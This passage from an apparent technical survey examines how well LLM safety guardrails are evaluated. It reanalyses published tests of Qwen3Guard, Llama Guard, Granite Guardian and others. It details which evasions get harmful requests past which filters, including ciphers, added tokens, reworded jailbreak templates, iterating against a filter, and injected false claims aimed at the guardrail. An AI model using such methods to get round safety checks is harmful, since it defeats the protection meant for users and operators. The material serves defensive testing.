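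A score can be too high even when no test prompt was in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 collections of prompts and trained probes on the activations of several open models. Some collections contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe can score well by using features that identify a prompt's source, such as email formatting, instead of features of attacks. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing, the AUROC was 0.912. On the six collections that come with their own test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the probe was not trained on that collection.

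Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 97% of the time, so the shortcut is available. The shortcut may not explain the whole gap, because removing 14 shortcut features from the probe hardly changed its score. Fomin also points out that holding out a collection measures how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar data, not how well it performs against an attacker.

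A tester usually can't retrain a vendor's guardrail with one collection of prompts left out. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. An outsider would struggle to rule out overlap between those samples and any popular test. The practical alternative is to use prompts written or collected after the guardrail's release.

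A detector may score lower on new prompts because the new test sets a different task, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. One version had an F1 score of 0.87 on 50 prompts written by an LLM and 0.667 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They acknowledge that the first test partly leaked, which could explain the difference. But the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, and contain no jailbreaks or injections, so a detector built for attacks may have nothing to detect. Fomin found that one dedicated injection detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in his data. The 0.667 is also uninformative, because a detector that flags every prompt in an evenly split test gets the same score.

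### Young's test of ten guardrails

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran 1,445 prompts once each through ten open guardrails, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversation. Young added 145 new prompts, most of which give a professional or personal pretext for the request.

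Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell 57 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that generalisation should be the primary measure of a guardrail, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or the smaller LlamaGuard-3-1B may be the better choice for operators who expect new attacks.

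Accuracy is a poor basis for that advice because the two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless (93% harmful). (The rows of Young's table of sources add up to 1,545, but its totals and the counts by category fit these numbers.) A guardrail that approved everything would be right on 500 of the 1,300 public prompts, or 38%, and on 10 of the 145 new ones, or 7%. Its accuracy would fall by 32 points although its behaviour had not changed.

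The published figures are detailed enough to separate the two effects. Young gives each guardrail's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts, which for Qwen3Guard-8B is 82.0%. The calculation then goes:

- harmful prompts caught in total: 0.820 × 935 ≈ 767
- new prompts judged correctly: 0.338 × 145 ≈ 49
- new harmful prompts caught: between 39 and 49, depending on how many of the 10 harmless ones are among the 49
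- detection on new harmful prompts: 39/135 to 49/135, or 29% to 36%
- detection on public harmful prompts: (767 − 49)/800 to (767 − 39)/800, or 90% to 91%

Qwen3Guard's detection rate collapsed from about nine in ten of the public harmful prompts to about one in three of the new ones.

By contrast, LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on public prompts to 24.8% on new ones. It caught 21.8% of all harmful prompts, or about 204, and judged about 36 of the new prompts correctly. It therefore caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new harmful prompts (19% to 27%) and between 168 and 178 of the 800 public ones (21% to 22%). Nearly all of the 26-point drop occurred because the new set has few harmless prompts, which this guardrail almost always approves.

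The same calculation works for the nine guardrails whose accuracy Young breaks down in this way:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
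| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty in these ranges. Young puts the margin of error on the new set at ±8.2 points. That could account for the entire difference for LlamaGuard-3-8B and for the smallest accuracy gap, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5 points, but not for Qwen3Guard's drop.

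The table also shows that a small drop in accuracy isn't evidence of robustness, because a guardrail that catches few public prompts has little accuracy to lose. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest accuracy gap, while its sibling, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, has a gap of 38 points. Yet the two catch about the same share of new harmful prompts, and the 3.3 model catches 82% of the public ones, compared with half for the 3.2 model. The 3.3 model also judged 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 66% for the 3.2 model, so an operator would have no reason to prefer the guardrail with the smaller drop.

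LlamaGuard-3-8B scored poorly on the public prompts, although it did very well in other tests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives it an F1 score of 99.0 on the harmful prompts of HarmBench, another public benchmark. The difference is probably because 700 of Young's 800 public harmful prompts are jailbreaks and only 100 are plain requests. In Fomin's tests, a version of Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category, whereas Meta leaves jailbreak detection to Prompt Guard, so part of the gap between Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard on the public set comes from their different purposes.

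### Why the new prompts were hard

Young raises contamination as a possible cause of the collapse but says the data can't prove it. Differences in prompt style are at least as plausible. The harmful JailbreakBench requests are blunt, and the ten guardrails together got between 9% and 28% of them wrong, depending on the topic. They got about 55% of the public jailbreaks wrong, even though any developer could have trained on them. For the new prompts, the error rate was 77% with a research pretext and 97% with a business pretext. These figures count unreadable answers as errors.

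A tester could tell the two explanations apart by writing some new prompts in the blunt style of JailbreakBench and others with a pretext. If detection fell on both kinds, memorised test items would be a plausible cause. If it fell only on the prompts with a pretext, the pretext would be the more likely cause. Young's new set includes ten direct requests for dangerous help, too few to settle the question.

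Many of the new prompts are also only debatably harmful. In one example, a customer explains that a death in the family delayed a return and asks for a refund anyway. A boundary case asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and a research prompt asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Young reports very high agreement among the annotators (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but annotators can agree on a rule that a guardrail's developer never adopted. Qwen3Guard's published policy doesn't forbid asking for a late refund, so "safe" is the correct answer under that policy.

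For Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the new set to reach 80%, more than half of the harmful labels (at least 74 of 135) would have to be wrong, even if every wrong label belonged to a prompt it failed to flag. But the business and research pretexts account for 75 of the prompts, and some of the printed examples of each are open to dispute. The drop in flagging is therefore well established, but the drop in detecting harmful prompts could be considerably smaller.

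Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", which would be a natural verdict on an ambiguous request with a respectable pretext. Young does not say how the software that read the verdicts treated this label. If it counted "controversial" as safe or as unreadable, the scoring caused part of the collapse.

Ming and colleagues provide a separate check, using test sets built from prompts that reached Sangfor's customers between April and June 2026. Alibaba can't have trained Qwen3Guard on these prompts, because it released the model months earlier. Qwen3Guard-8B had F1 scores between 78 and 93 on three new styles of jailbreak, which disguise familiar requests. It scored between 21 and 63 on three kinds of harm that Sangfor's guardrail had not covered before, which appear in plain language on unfamiliar topics, such as false claims about territory. Young's prompts are closer to this second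 group, since few of them hide the words of the request.

These scores need some caution because Qwen3Guard may be flagging many harmless prompts despite its F1 of 86 on the role-play set. Sangfor's original guardrail scored 84 on the same prompts while flagging two thirds of the harmless ones. Several of the researchers also work for Sangfor, and they chose these threats because their own guardrail had missed or mishandled them. Even so, the results suggest that Qwen3Guard had not merely memorised public benchmarks. Its performance on new prompts depends heavily on what is new about them, and a test report should state that.

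### Guardrails that answer instead of classifying

Young found that two of the guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When one prompt asked for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, the Granite model wrote it. Young detected these cases automatically, by looking for long conversational replies, and checked a sample by hand.

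This probably happens because both models began as general-purpose assistants, and further training as classifiers didn't fully remove their tendency to answer prompts. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guardrail itself generates harmful text. In most systems, though, the user never sees the guardrail's output, which other software checks for a verdict. If that software finds no verdict and blocks the request or calls for a person, the failure is visible and recoverable. But if it treats anything other than "unsafe" as permission, the attacker gets through unnoticed.

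The choice between blocking and allowing prompts when the guardrail's reply is unreadable matters most for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which has the smallest accuracy gap. It flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and approved 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so apparently drew replies that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict, a larger group than the conversational answers alone. If an operator blocks the unreadable cases, this guardrail stops about 87% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones. If the operator allows them, it stops about 50% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Young's accuracy figures count unreadable replies as wrong for both kinds of prompt, so they don't reflect either policy.

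A developer can prevent this failure by having the guardrail return only a score, as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can. The score may still be wrong, but the guardrail can't generate an article. Young instead let each model generate up to 128 tokens and then searched the text for a verdict.

The wording around the prompt also affects the result. Young tested five of the guardrails with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed within one point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a wider gap than most of those between neighbouring guardrails in the overall ranking. A tester should use the template that the developer recommends and publish it with the scores, because a guardrail may do much worse with the wrong template.

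### Ten published attacks against six filters

Unlike Young, who tested guardrails by themselves, Xin and colleagues tested them as part of a complete system, usually with filters on both the request and the answer. They merged five public benchmarks and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as a request for the history of a weapon to match a request for instructions. They then applied ten published attacks to seven models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks included some that refine a prompt by optimisation, some that use another LLM to write it, and one that builds up over several turns.

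Nearly all of the attacks were detectable by at least one of the six filters. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier papers, which attacked models with no filter around them, overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The table below gives detection and false alarm rates on prompts with no attack added, followed by the lowest and highest pass rates across combinations of attack and target. A prompt passes if neither check flags it.

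| Filter | Harmful caught, no attack | Harmless flagged | Pass rate under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0–81% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0–48% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0–82% |
| GradSafe (requests only) | 97% | 12% | 2–100% |
| OpenAI o3, prompted as a judge | 99% | 14% | 0–9% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | Mostly 0% |

The table omits a few published figures that can't be correct. For one attack on GPT-4o, for example, Prompt Guard reportedly flagged 99% of the requests, yet 29% passed both checks.

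Detection by "at least one filter" is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the threshold Xin and colleagues used, Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt, so its near-perfect detection of attacks does not show that it can tell the two apart. An operator who ran all six filters and blocked any prompt that at least one flagged would block every harmless prompt too. An operator also could not know in advance which filter to rely on for a given attack.

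The result for o3 is more impressive because this general-purpose reasoning model had no special training as a guardrail, yet no attack on any of the seven targets had a pass rate above 9%. However, it flagged 14% of the matched harmless prompts, and it took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the same harmless prompts and took a fraction of a second, but some attacks got nearly half of their prompts past it. Both would probably have a lower false alarm rate in ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts deliberately share the topics of the harmful ones.

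Many of the false alarms involve history or public affairs. The filters wrongly flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved and one for a poem about the Holocaust. As with Young's prompts, some labels are arguable. The harmless set includes a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely, and flagging it may be caution rather than a mistake.

### Whether evasion costs the attacker anything

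Xin and colleagues also found that attacks that evade the filters tend to be less successful at making the model misbehave. One attack worked on 98% or 99% of the prompts against three of the open models, but OpenAI's moderation filter stopped it every time. Another, which presents requests as programming tasks, often passed that filter but worked on fewer than half of the prompts against all five open models. If this trade-off held generally, even a guardrail that attackers could evade would help, because they would have to use weaker attacks to do so.

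However, part of the trade-off comes from what the pass rate counts. It covers all harmful prompts, including those that the target model refused. The output filter correctly lets refusals through, but a refused prompt still counts as having passed if the input filter also missed it. An attack that usually fails will therefore tend to have a high pass rate. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged at most 10% of the programming attack's requests, whichever model was the target. Against Vicuna-7B the attack worked 12% of the time and passed 81% of the time, while against GPT-4o it worked 71% of the time and passed 41%. The requests were about equally hard to detect in both cases, but GPT-4o produced more harmful answers for the output filter to catch.

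A better measure is the share of prompts that get past the filters and also produce a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues report this only for input checks, and only on Mistral-7B. An attack that rewords a request and sets it inside a scenario succeeded against the model on about 85% of the prompts. It both got past the input check and succeeded on 53% of all prompts with OpenAI's check, 10% with Llama Guard and 2% with o3. A check on the answer would have stopped some of the attacks that got past OpenAI's input check.

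The attacks in the main experiment also had no information about the filters. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues let one attack continue until its result passed OpenAI's moderation filter and a judge rated the answer harmful. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make attacks require more effort, which is true, but one or two extra automated rounds take little effort. The test covered one attack, one target model and one of the weaker filters, so it doesn't show how a similar attack would do against o3.

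*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported that attacks which got past a model's safeguards also made its answers less useful. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger evasion did not reduce the jailbroken model's capability. The loss of quality in earlier tests may therefore reflect the models of the time more than jailbreaks in general. Operators estimating the damage from a missed request would be safer assuming that the attacker gets an answer as good as the model can give.

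## Testing with misspelled, encoded and altered text

Large language models can often read text that people find nearly illegible, but guardrails often handle it much worse. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that many models still performed well on text scrambled so heavily that people could barely read it.

A guardrail is usually much smaller than the model it protects and is trained mostly on ordinary text. An altered word breaks into tokens that the guardrail has rarely seen in examples labelled unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez note that most open guardrails learned from data derived from one collection of conversations, which is unlikely to have included ciphers. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, uses the term "mismatched generalization" for weakness against requests that look very different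 from the text used in safety training.

A guardrail's size alone doesn't predict how well it handles altered text. For *PL-Guard* (2025), Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues labelled 900 Polish texts by hand, then made a second version of them with typing errors, scanning errors and altered accents. A classifier built on HerBERT, a small Polish language model, had an F1 score of 0.927 on the clean texts and 0.913 on the altered ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, which is about 65 times as large, fell from 0.840 to 0.753. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge with one example per category, fell from 0.841 to 0.542.

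An altered request is only dangerous if the main model can still read it:

share at risk = P(guardrail misses) × P(main model understands, given a miss)

An encoded attack works only if the guardrail misses the request and the main model can decode it. If a guardrail misses every request in some cipher but the model can decode only a tenth of them, at most 10% of the requests are at risk. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that activation probes on a Llama 3.1 model had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on five ciphers, apparently because the model itself couldn't read them. Most robustness tests, including Bassani and Sanchez's, measure only how often the guardrail misses requests.

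### The categories of alteration

Published tests mostly use five kinds of altered text. Misspellings resemble typing mistakes. Disguised keywords change the appearance of only the most revealing words. Ciphers encode the text. Veiled wording hints at the request through normally spelled euphemisms or metaphors. Meaningless tokens added to an intact request shift the guardrail's score, so they are closer to an adversarial example than to obfuscation.

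Attackers use such disguises against real services. In live traffic, the Sangfor guardrail that Ming and colleagues studied missed requests that users had rewritten in classical Chinese or disguised with mathematical symbols.

### Llama Guard 3 8B, step by step

Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guardrails, and two versions of a general-purpose Mistral model prompted to act as guardrails, on 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. This section focuses on Llama Guard 3 8B because it accounted for 56% of all guardrail downloads from Hugging Face as of February 2025.

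The table gives its results. For categories with several kinds of alteration, the second column shows the range across them, and the third counts a request as missed if any of them got it past the guardrail.

| Alteration | Harmful missed, each kind | Harmful missed, best kind per request | Safe flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | – | 0% |
| Misspelling (5 kinds) | 6–13% | 20% | 0–2% |
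| Disguised keywords (6 kinds) | 2–22% | 32% | 0–21% |
| Veiled wording | 32% | – | Not tested |
| Ciphers (3 kinds) | 71–100% | 100% | 0–48% |
| One added token | 54% | – | Not tested |
| Two added tokens | 95% | – | Not tested |
| Four added tokens | 100% | – | Not tested |

(For disguised keywords, Bassani and Sanchez's discussion gives 0.30, but their table of results has 0.32.)

Misspellings and disguised keywords seem to degrade guardrails gradually. No single kind of misspelling got more than 13 of the 100 requests through, though an attacker who could choose the best one for each request would get 20 through. Both figures still count as severe on Bassani and Sanchez's strict scale. With so few prompts, the differences between kinds of misspelling could easily be chance.

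Detection collapsed against the ciphers. The least effective one got 71 of the 100 requests through, and another got all of them through. But the categories don't lie on a common scale of strength, so the table can't show whether detection would fall smoothly between a disguised keyword and a full cipher.

Attacks that add tokens can be measured by the number added, and the first token causes most of the drop in detection, raising the guardrail's miss rate from 1% to 54%. A search program chose the tokens using the guardrail's internal calculations, which anyone can access if the model is free to download. The attack would be harder to mount against a guardrail whose weights are private. The attacker would also still have to get past the main model's refusals.

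With one added token, ten of the other 14 models had lower miss rates than Llama Guard 3 8B. The lowest was 8%, and the average across all 15 models was 44.5%. With four added tokens, every model missed at least 81% of requests. Twelve of the 15 missed every request when the attacker could choose among the three ciphers.

Attacks that usually fail can still succeed when an attacker can choose among many of them. Bassani and Sanchez also placed the 100 requests in 84 jailbreak templates from public forums. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% on average, but each request got through in at least one template.

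### Guardrails that detect odd text

IBM's four Granite Guardian models appear far more robust than Llama Guard. An attacker who could choose the most effective kind of keyword disguise for each request got at most 7% of harmful requests past any of them. The results on safe prompts explain much of this apparent robustness. The next table shows results for one kind of keyword disguise, applied to both harmful and safe prompts.

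| Guardrail | Harmful flagged | Safe flagged | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 21% | 69 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 3% | 56 |

The last column is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so a guardrail that ignored harm would score zero. The Granite models score near zero because they were reacting to the odd spelling. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked them first.

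Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 29% of the harmful requests in one cipher, but the same check shows that it also flagged 48% of the safe ones, so the 29% is not good evidence of partial robustness.

The Granite models don't respond to all altered text this way. With a different disguise, the two 8B versions missed at most 1% of harmful requests and flagged at most 1% of safe ones. So only particular alterations seem to cause the problem, perhaps ones that appeared in training mainly on harmful examples. When harmful requests were veiled, the Granite models missed 3–9% and the other models missed 21–51%, but Bassani and Sanchez wrote no veiled versions of the safe prompts, so the test can't show how often the models would wrongly flag them.

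An early version of HaloGuard, a guardrail from the company Astroware AI, shows how training can cause this. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers had translated only the harmful half of their training data. The guardrail then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence, because it had learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. The developers fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in each language, and they also apply encodings and other surface changes to both kinds.

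An operator could sensibly block anything the guardrail can't read, since few people write innocent requests in cipher. Some defences deliberately block odd text. One of the baselines in *DecipherGuard* (2025) uses a small language model to measure how improbable a text is, and blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe prompts were flagged.

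Misspelling is different because innocent users often do it. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged between 40% and 62% of safe prompts with misspelled keywords, while three other Granite Guardian models flagged between 7% and 27%. Those prompts misspell every keyword, which is more errors than most people make, but false flags would affect people who write quickly or in a second language. A filter for odd-looking text also would not catch veiled wording, which looks normal.

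### Rewording a known attack

Bassani and Sanchez ran one test aimed directly at memorisation. They took a published jailbreak template that sets a request inside layers of fiction and reworded it without changing its logic. As before, the figures are based on the attacker's best of five versions for each request.

| Guardrail | Missed, original wording | Missed, new wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
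| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0% | 51% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 2% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 68% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 27% | 87% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 80% |

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on this attack or similar ones. The evidence for this is good for Granite. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version, the Granite models flagged at least 92% of *safe* requests placed in the original template, so they were evidently recognising the template.

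It is weaker for ShieldGemma, which flagged none of the safe requests there. The new wording may be a stronger attack, since miss rates rose for nearly every model, including some that the original had already fooled most of the time. Llama Guard 2 was the exception, with its miss rate falling from 90% to 81%. Either way, a good score against a famous template is little evidence of how a model will do against a reworded one, and a tester can reword a template very quickly.

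### Whether the worst harms are better protected

A fall in detection does less damage if the guardrail mostly misses minor harms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *POLY-GUARD* with a benchmark built from more than 150 official policies. They attached text to harmful requests, refined that text using the guardrails' responses, and measured how often the attacks succeeded on requests that all five of their strongest guardrails had caught without the added text. On average, the attacks succeeded 20% of the time against WildGuard, a guardrail from the Allen Institute for AI, and 93% of the time against a Granite Guardian model.

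Kang and colleagues classified severity using categories from the EU AI Act, which bans some practices outright and regulates others less strictly. All five guardrails resisted attacks better on banned practices, such as subliminal manipulation, than on less strictly regulated ones, such as biased insurance decisions. The attack success rate against WildGuard was close to zero for banned practices. They suggest that severe cases are clearer and so would receive higher scores, which would have to fall further to drop below the threshold.

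That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one area of law, and a legal ban isn't a measure of how severe the harm is. Bassani and Sanchez's 100 prompts were all blatant and serious, yet ciphers and added tokens still got most of them past Llama Guard 3 8B. Clear harm may protect only against weak alterations. Kang and colleagues also tested their attacks only on harmful requests, so some of WildGuard's robustness could come from reacting to the odd text attached to them.

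### Newer guardrails and Russian text

The guardrails that Bassani and Sanchez tested date from 2023 and 2024. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) has the best comparison of newer ones. It tests 15 guardrails on Russian requests, both clean and with eight kinds of alteration. Five of the results follow.

| Guardrail | Missed, clean | Missed, altered | Safe flagged, clean | Safe flagged, altered |
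| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Qwen3Guard degrades gently here. Llama Guard 4's miss rate falls from 38% to 16% under attack, but its false alarms more than triple, which again suggests that it is reacting to odd text. The alterations don't include full ciphers, so this is a milder test than Bassani and Sanchez's. The rise in false alarms is only approximate because many requests in the clean safe set have no altered version.

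F1 scores would have hidden most of this. Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 0.80 on clean requests to 0.89 on altered ones, even though both of its error rates got worse. F1 rose because 43% of the altered requests are harmful, compared with 8% of the clean ones, and a larger share of flags are correct when more requests are harmful.

Oblakov and colleagues developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro and wrote these test sets, which they also used during development. They describe the guardrail's weaknesses in unusual detail. It missed 31% of harmful requests rewritten in informal language, its highest miss rate for any alteration. It had not seen this alteration in training. Its highest false alarm rate was 26%, on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

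The guardrail's knowledge of that layout was also narrow. In an earlier build, the training examples converted six letters differently from the test, and the guardrail missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers made the conversions match and rebalanced the data, it missed 12.5%. They also added training data in six rounds and changed the training objective once, but reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other. All these experiments used a small model, so a larger one might avoid this trade-off.

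### Other languages

A harmful request can evade a guardrail without being altered if it is in a language the guardrail doesn't support. Russian isn't one of the eight languages Llama Guard 3 officially supports, which probably explains why it missed 43% of the unaltered Russian requests. HaloGuard likewise had much higher miss rates on translated harmful prompts than on English ones before its training included other languages.

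Developers have extended guardrails to more languages in different ways. *PolyGuard* (2025), which is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, describes a guardrail trained on 1.91 million conversations in 17 languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a model trained on 13 widely used languages, chosen so that the training would also help it handle related languages among a set of 100.

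A guardrail can still detect some kinds of harm much better than others in the same language. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on Polish text. It caught 98.5% of a set of harmful requests but had an F1 score of only 0.26 on cyberbullying. Much of the shortfall arose because the model labelled 454 of the 851 cyberbullying texts "controversial", which the researchers counted as safe.

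English isn't always the safest language, at least for models' own refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests these refusals, not separate guardrails, in 61 model configurations and ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results, so a native speaker should check machine-translated prompts. Otherwise, a garbled prompt may count as a miss.

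### Cleaning text before classification

An operator can also undo alterations before the text reaches the guardrail. This step, called normalisation, replaces look-alike characters with ordinary ones, deletes invisible characters and repairs spacing. It needs no retraining and takes almost no compute.

Górski and colleagues measured the benefit of cleaning altered text on 520 harmful Polish prompts with six alterations. Their classifier's average F1 across five categories of harm was 0.496 on clean text, 0.405 on altered text and 0.473 on altered text after cleaning, so cleaning recovered about three quarters of the loss. It completely undid the substitution of look-alike letters, but when several alterations were combined, it raised F1 only from 0.343 to 0.426. The researchers wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapted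 to the cleaning might do better. Because all the prompts were harmful, the test did not measure false alarms.

Research on detectors of AI-written text gives some idea of the harm that cleaning text can do. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector wrongly attribute 98.5% of human texts to AI, and cleaning brought the rate back to 1%. But a larger table of look-alike characters did worse than a small, hand-picked one, even though it reversed 98% of the substitutions compared with 62%. The larger table failed to restore detection and increased false accusations on unaltered human text for four of nine detectors, while the small table increased them for none.

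That paper also argues that published results for such attacks depend mainly on whether anyone cleaned the text first. The same may hold for guardrails, since Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning could prevent some of the misses caused by misspellings. A robustness test should therefore include whatever cleaning the deployed system does.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), also about AI-written text, reports that cleaning text helps when a classifier is in use, but that cleaning the training data removes altered examples the classifier could have learned from.

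Some unusual characters carry information. In Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese, an invisible space can mark where a word ends, according to *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning scanned books. That system uses its most aggressive normalisation only to find duplicate passages and never stores the result, because the normalisation loses too much information. An operator could keep the original text and have the guardrail score both it and the normalised version. Flagging a request when either score exceeds the threshold would catch more attacks, but could nearly double false alarms.

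Ciphers need decoding, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) cites a study of guardrails that decode text before classifying it, in which decoding accuracy limited the benefit. Veiled wording has nothing to clean or decode, but training may help with rewording in general. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that paraphrases with the same meaning could considerably shift the scores of six open guardrails. Training the guardrails to score such paraphrases alike reduced the variation by about 58% and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. An attacker who searches for a euphemism that gets past the guardrail is a harder test than ordinary paraphrases.

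## Testing with prompt injection and false claims aimed at the guardrail

Suppose an employee submits an expense claim, and an AI assistant reads the attached receipt and decides whether to pay. The receipt might contain a hidden instruction to approve the claim, which the guardrail should detect before the assistant acts on it. But the guardrail also reads the receipt, which might include a false note, aimed at the guardrail, saying that another scanner has already cleared the receipt. If the note lowers the guardrail's score far enough, the hidden instruction reaches the assistant.

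To test a guardrail against text aimed at the assistant, the tester counts how many planted instructions the guardrail detects. To test it against text aimed at the guardrail itself, the tester adds a false claim to inputs that the guardrail already flags and counts how many verdicts change. Content moderators need the second test as much as injection detectors do, because an attacker can add a false claim to any text that a guardrail checks.

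### What a fair test holds fixed

A comparison of guardrails should hold three things fixed: the payload (the text the attacker adds), the policy the guardrail applies, and the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Li and colleagues did this in a test of eight systems: Jev, two GPT models, three GLM models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. On the moderation task, Jev received the vendor's recommended questions in its own format, and the GPT and GLM models received the same questions as written instructions. Li and colleagues gave every system the same attacker text and applied the same thresholds to the probabilities it returned. The study covered four tasks and fifty attack variants from thirteen families, using 64,478 calls. Most conditions had 100 cases.

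When the same input was resubmitted, Jev changed its decision on 1.0% of the moderation cases and none of the phishing emails. The GPT and GLM judges changed theirs on 4.8% to 8.6% of the moderation cases and 1.5% to 5.2% of the emails. (Li and colleagues summarise the range for these judges as 4.0% to 8.6%.) Jev's stability comes partly from the policy's thresholds, because its raw severity score changed on 75% of the repeats but rarely crossed one. One attack succeeded on 6% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged, but that judge changed 7.5% of its moderation decisions without any attack.

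Other parts of the test can fail unnoticed. In Li and colleagues' first run, the model that translated harmful requests into Chinese silently refused 43% of them. The attack seemed to succeed 8% of the time against Jev and 23% to 38% of the time against the other judges. After they translated every request, the attack succeeded 8% to 14% of the time across all six judges, and the gap between Jev and the others disappeared.

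Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded agent runs under two rules. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the agent also had to use the attacker's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment.

### Choosing the control

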